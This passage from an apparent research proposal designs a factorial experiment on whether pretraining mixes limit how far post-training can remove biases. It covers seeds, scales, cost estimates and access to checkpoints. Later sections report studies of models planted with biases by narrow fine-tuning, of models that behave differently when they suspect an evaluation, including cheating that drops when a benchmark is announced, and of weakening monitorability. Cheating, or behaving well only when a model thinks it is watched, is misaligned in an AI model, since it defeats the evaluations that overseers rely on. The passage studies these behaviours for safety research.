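Some assistants get no examples about the bias because developers often fail to anticipate a problem. The safety data that Tice and colleagues used, for instance, seldom dealt with the behaviour they tested. A pretraining difference that survives such training might disappear once the training addresses it. Increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 200,000 shows whether the remaining difference is still shrinking or has levelled off.

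Repeated runs are needed because two runs that differ only in their random seed can behave differently. Published error bars often measure other kinds of variation. Tice and colleagues' error bars show how much results vary between eight prompt formats, and Sam and colleagues' show how much they vary when the same model generates its answers again. Neither shows how much results would vary if the researchers pretrained the model again. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, but a claim about a small remaining difference requires measuring the variation between seeds directly.

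The researchers would test each assistant's answers on tasks that resemble the post-training examples and on tasks that don't, such as stories. They would also delete any remaining link between engineering and men from the activations and check whether biased answers become rarer. Deletion matters because adding a direction can mislead researchers about what drives a behaviour. In Askin and colleagues' experiment with an artificial language, adding one direction to an aligned model reduced its aligned answers from 96% to 23%. Subtracting the same direction from a misaligned model raised its aligned answers only from 55% to 64%. The direction could produce misaligned answers, but it accounted for only a small part of the misalignment that training had produced.

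Finally, the researchers would train copies of each assistant on unrelated text or on a few biased examples, and then try to repair any damage. Repair may be easy. Askin and colleagues started with ordinary language models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned, and brought misalignment close to zero by fine-tuning them on good examples of almost any single task. If two assistants fail at different rates but are equally easy to repair, the difference in their pretraining matters less to a developer who can retrain them.

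To test a general claim, the experiment should include at least two biases, one a simple association and the other a tendency that takes longer to learn. In the artificial language, pretraining affected how far a later fault spread on the hardest task but not on the easiest.

### Results for and against a limit

If pretraining limits what post-training can change, assistants should keep reflecting their pretraining mixes however developers post-train them. The table lists what would support or weaken this argument.

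| Measurement | Supports a limit | Counts against a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between pretraining mixes as corrective examples increase | Levels off well above zero with every method | Closes with at least one method |
| Tasks unlike the corrective examples | The gap remains | The gap closes here too |
| Deleting what remains of the association | Biased answers become rarer | Answers stay the same |
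| Further training on unrelated text | Assistants drift back towards their own base models | The gap stays closed |

A single method would refute a general limit for the bias in question if it passed all four tests and left the assistants with a low rate of biased answers. The low rate is necessary because post-training could close the gap between the assistants by making them all equally biased. If all three methods fail, the result is less conclusive, since another method might succeed. A bias that appears in every assistant but in none of the base models would be evidence that post-training created it, provided the test could have detected it in the base models.

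A result between these extremes seems likely. Post-training might close the gap, but only with many corrective examples. Researchers could test this by counting how many examples each model needs before fewer than 5% of its answers are biased. If the model pretrained on extra biased text needs 100,000 examples and the one pretrained on counterexamples needs 1,000, post-training can correct both, but a developer with several hundred biases to correct might find it easier to change the pretraining data.

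### The choice of scale

Researchers also want to know whether a post-training method works equally well on every base model. If it does not, the outcome contains an interaction, which is a part that depends on the combination of base model and method. Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale, as these invented misalignment rates show:

| Invented example | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
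| Base model A | 40% | 20% |
| Base model B | 20% | 10% |

Replacing method 1 with method 2 lowers misalignment by 20 percentage points in A and by 10 in B, an interaction of 10 points. As a ratio there is no interaction, because method 2 halves the rate in both models. In log-odds the interaction is

$$\left(\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}-\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)-\left(\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}-\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right)\approx 0.98-0.81=0.17$$

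All three calculations are correct, so a researcher could use the same results to call alignment separable or inseparable from pretraining. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the data. Log-odds suit a test of the theory because, according to the formula for preference optimisation, the same reward and penalty will shift the log-odds between two answers by the same amount in any reference model. Percentage points are better for estimating how many bad answers users will receive.

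Pretraining can matter a great deal even without an interaction. In the example, the two effects are separate on the ratio scale, yet A misbehaves twice as often as B with either method. A developer could predict the effect of method 2 on a new base model but would still need to choose the base model carefully. If method 2 instead reduced misalignment to 1% in both models, there would be an interaction on all three scales, but the result would be evidence against a limit because the method would have removed the difference between A and B.

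Small interactions are hard to detect. Suppose that repeating the post-training changes an assistant's log-odds by a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 1.6 percentage points at a rate of 20%. If each base model goes through both methods, the standard error of the interaction with $k$ pretraining runs per mix is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

provided there are enough test questions to make sampling error negligible. With three runs per mix, the standard error is about 0.12, too large to distinguish 0.17 from zero. With six runs it is about 0.08, which would barely be enough. The design with 12 base models could therefore find large interactions but would miss small ones.

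### What the experiment would cost

Tice and colleagues report that training each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Twelve such runs would take about 240,000 GPU-hours and, at the team's figure of roughly $35,000 per model, cost about $420,000.

The SFT would add little compute. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens for it, or roughly 145 hours at the same compute per token, so 108 assistants would need about 16,000 hours. Reinforcement learning can take far more compute because the model has to generate its own attempts. Lambert cites a production run at Microsoft AI in which the median attempt took 7 minutes in mathematics and science and 93 minutes in software engineering. Using short questions could avoid most of this extra compute.

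Askin and colleagues think a controlled study of this kind in natural language would require too much compute to be practical. That may be true for many university groups, but $420,000 is a small sum for a leading AI company.

A cheaper version would start every model from the same checkpoint after 500 billion tokens and vary only the last 50 billion. If cost follows the number of tokens, each branch takes

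$$20{,}000 \times \frac{50}{550} \approx 1{,}800 \text{ hours}$$

and 12 branches take about 22,000. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, since Tice and colleagues lengthened the passages from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens at this stage, which takes more computing per token. Researchers who begin with a released checkpoint do not have to pay for the first 500 billion tokens. The common starting point would probably also make the models' activations easier to compare.

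However, the cheaper version leaves out much of what the limiting argument is about:

- It cannot show what happens when a model never learns an association, because every branch has already read 500 billion tokens of ordinary text.
- It cannot test timing, which made a difference in the study by Sam and colleagues, because the branches separate only after 91% of the training.
- It cannot test whether repetition throughout pretraining makes a bias harder to remove, which is the central prediction of elasticity.
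- It cannot show how much results vary between full pretraining runs, because all the branches come from one run.

If post-training erased every difference between the branches, a defender of the limiting argument could reply that late additions are easier to erase, as Tice and colleagues found. A sensible plan is to use the branches, which take less compute than full runs, to find the most informative mixes and methods, then pretrain the two most different mixes in full, three times each. The six full runs would bring the total to about 142,000 hours before post-training.

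### Unfamiliar formats and unequal ability

Base models often handle test questions badly. The one in the geopolitical test, for example, hardly ever gave a permitted answer. To reduce this problem, Tice and colleagues included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining and repeated them during SFT. The factorial experiment could do the same for every model, using questions unrelated to the bias. Researchers should still compare the results with ordinary text continuations, because practice with a format may change how a model answers as well as whether it answers.

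Changing the pretraining mix can also change a model's general ability. After post-training, the model trained on text about aligned AI throughout pretraining scored 74% on ARC Easy, a test of school science, while the unfiltered model scored 85%. In the study by Sam and colleagues, the model that received safety data from the start scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while the one that received it after 60% of pretraining scored 5.8%. A model that is worse at interpreting two-choice questions will answer more randomly, which moves its misalignment rate towards 50%. Random answers cannot explain the low misalignment rate that Tice and colleagues found, since they would have raised it. But they could distort smaller differences, so each assistant's ability should be tested too.

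### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers could save even more by planting a bias in a finished model with a small, narrow dataset, as many studies of model organisms do. But this leaves unusually obvious traces, according to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which examined 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

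The researchers recorded each model's activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts before and after fine-tuning. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average difference in activations still revealed what the fine-tuning was about. One model had been trained on false facts about baking. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about baking a cake. An AI agent that could see such results was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only question the models.

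The researchers suspect that the models overfit to what all the training examples have in common. Deleting the trace made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model learned the intended behaviour less well.

These traces of fine-tuning could make an experiment on the limits of post-training misleading in two ways. A bias planted by fine-tuning might be easier to find and delete than one learned gradually from varied text. An internal test might also detect traces of the fine-tuning, which researchers could mistake for the bias. Spreading the biased examples through a pretraining mix, at perhaps 1% of the tokens, should reduce both problems.

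### Models that suspect a test

Test awareness is now common in the most capable models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look for cases in which test awareness shapes a choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures do not measure how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

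In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that offered an easy way to cheat, with or without an opening sentence announcing a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The sentence reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

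*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. This may explain peralice's result, since the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

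Test awareness can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is. This especially matters in a factorial experiment because post-training methods affect test awareness, as SFT and DPO did in Olmo 3. Two assistants that behave alike in real use could then get different scores, and the researchers might wrongly attribute the difference to how well each method removes a bias.

The researchers could give every assistant the same tasks with no mention of a test, a correct description of the test's purpose, or an incorrect one. If the gap between assistants with different pretraining mixes changes with the description, part of it comes from how the models interpret the test. Some tasks should also come from real use. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test may become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and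 colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

### From small models to large ones

The models that Tice and colleagues trained perform about as well as Llama 2, a model family from 2023. Nobody knows whether pretraining differences become more or less durable in larger models. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, the advantage of starting early grew with model size, but OpenAI found smaller gaps when it repeated the test of aligned documents on a larger model with different post-training.

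Training compute rises roughly in proportion to both parameters and tokens, so a single run with 69 billion parameters on the same text would take about 200,000 H100-hours. Branching from checkpoints would take less compute and allow a comparison across sizes. If checkpoints of both sizes were available, one branch would take about 450 H100-hours with 1.7 billion parameters and 18,000 with 69 billion. A trend across three or four sizes would be more informative than one result from a 7-billion-parameter model, although a trend can break when developers adopt a new training method.

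### Who has the checkpoints and data

The cheaper version requires a checkpoint from before midtraining, the midtraining data, the post-training examples and enough compute. Ai2 has released checkpoints and data from every stage of Olmo 3. Tice and colleagues have released their models, their tests and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents. An outside group could therefore begin with SFT and DPO now.

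Data for reinforcement learning are scarcer. In *There is no posttraining data commons*, Hall (2026) explains that pretraining uses documents, which people had already put online in enormous numbers for other reasons. Reinforcement learning uses tasks, and each task needs a world to act in, an intent, tools and a grader. Hall, who writes for Open Athena, an organisation that builds open models, points out that the parts missing from existing data may never have been recorded.

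Software projects have the best records, but even their material is mostly unusable. SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 had a suitable description and tests, and 2,294 became working tasks. OpenAI later had 93 developers check 1,699 of these, and they flagged more than two thirds for removal. There is no equivalent of a software test for whether a hiring decision is fair, so for the GRPO part of the experiment, researchers would have to write a grader themselves or use a reward model, which could introduce its own bias.

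Leading companies have the missing data, but their methods are becoming harder for outsiders to reproduce. Lambert warns that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming inaccessible because of its cost, much as pretraining was at the beginning of 2023. A typical recipe had three stages in 2022, whereas in 2026 several developers train many specialist models and then use them to teach a single final model. An open experiment with SFT, DPO and GRPO would establish the limits of those methods at the scale tested, but the methods behind the best assistants may have different limits.

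Outsiders sometimes gain access by agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week pilot in which the research organisation's staff will work at OpenAI and review the company's internal alignment evaluations. A factorial experiment would require a broader agreement, because outsiders would need to retrain models or have the company retrain them.

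A company could also run a small version without releasing any weights. Whenever it replaces a base model, it could train the old and new models on the old and new post-training data, in all four combinations, and publish the misalignment rate for each. As in cross-tuning, the two base models would differ in more than their pretraining text, so the results could not identify which data caused a difference, but they would show whether the company's latest post-training makes the choice of base model matter less.
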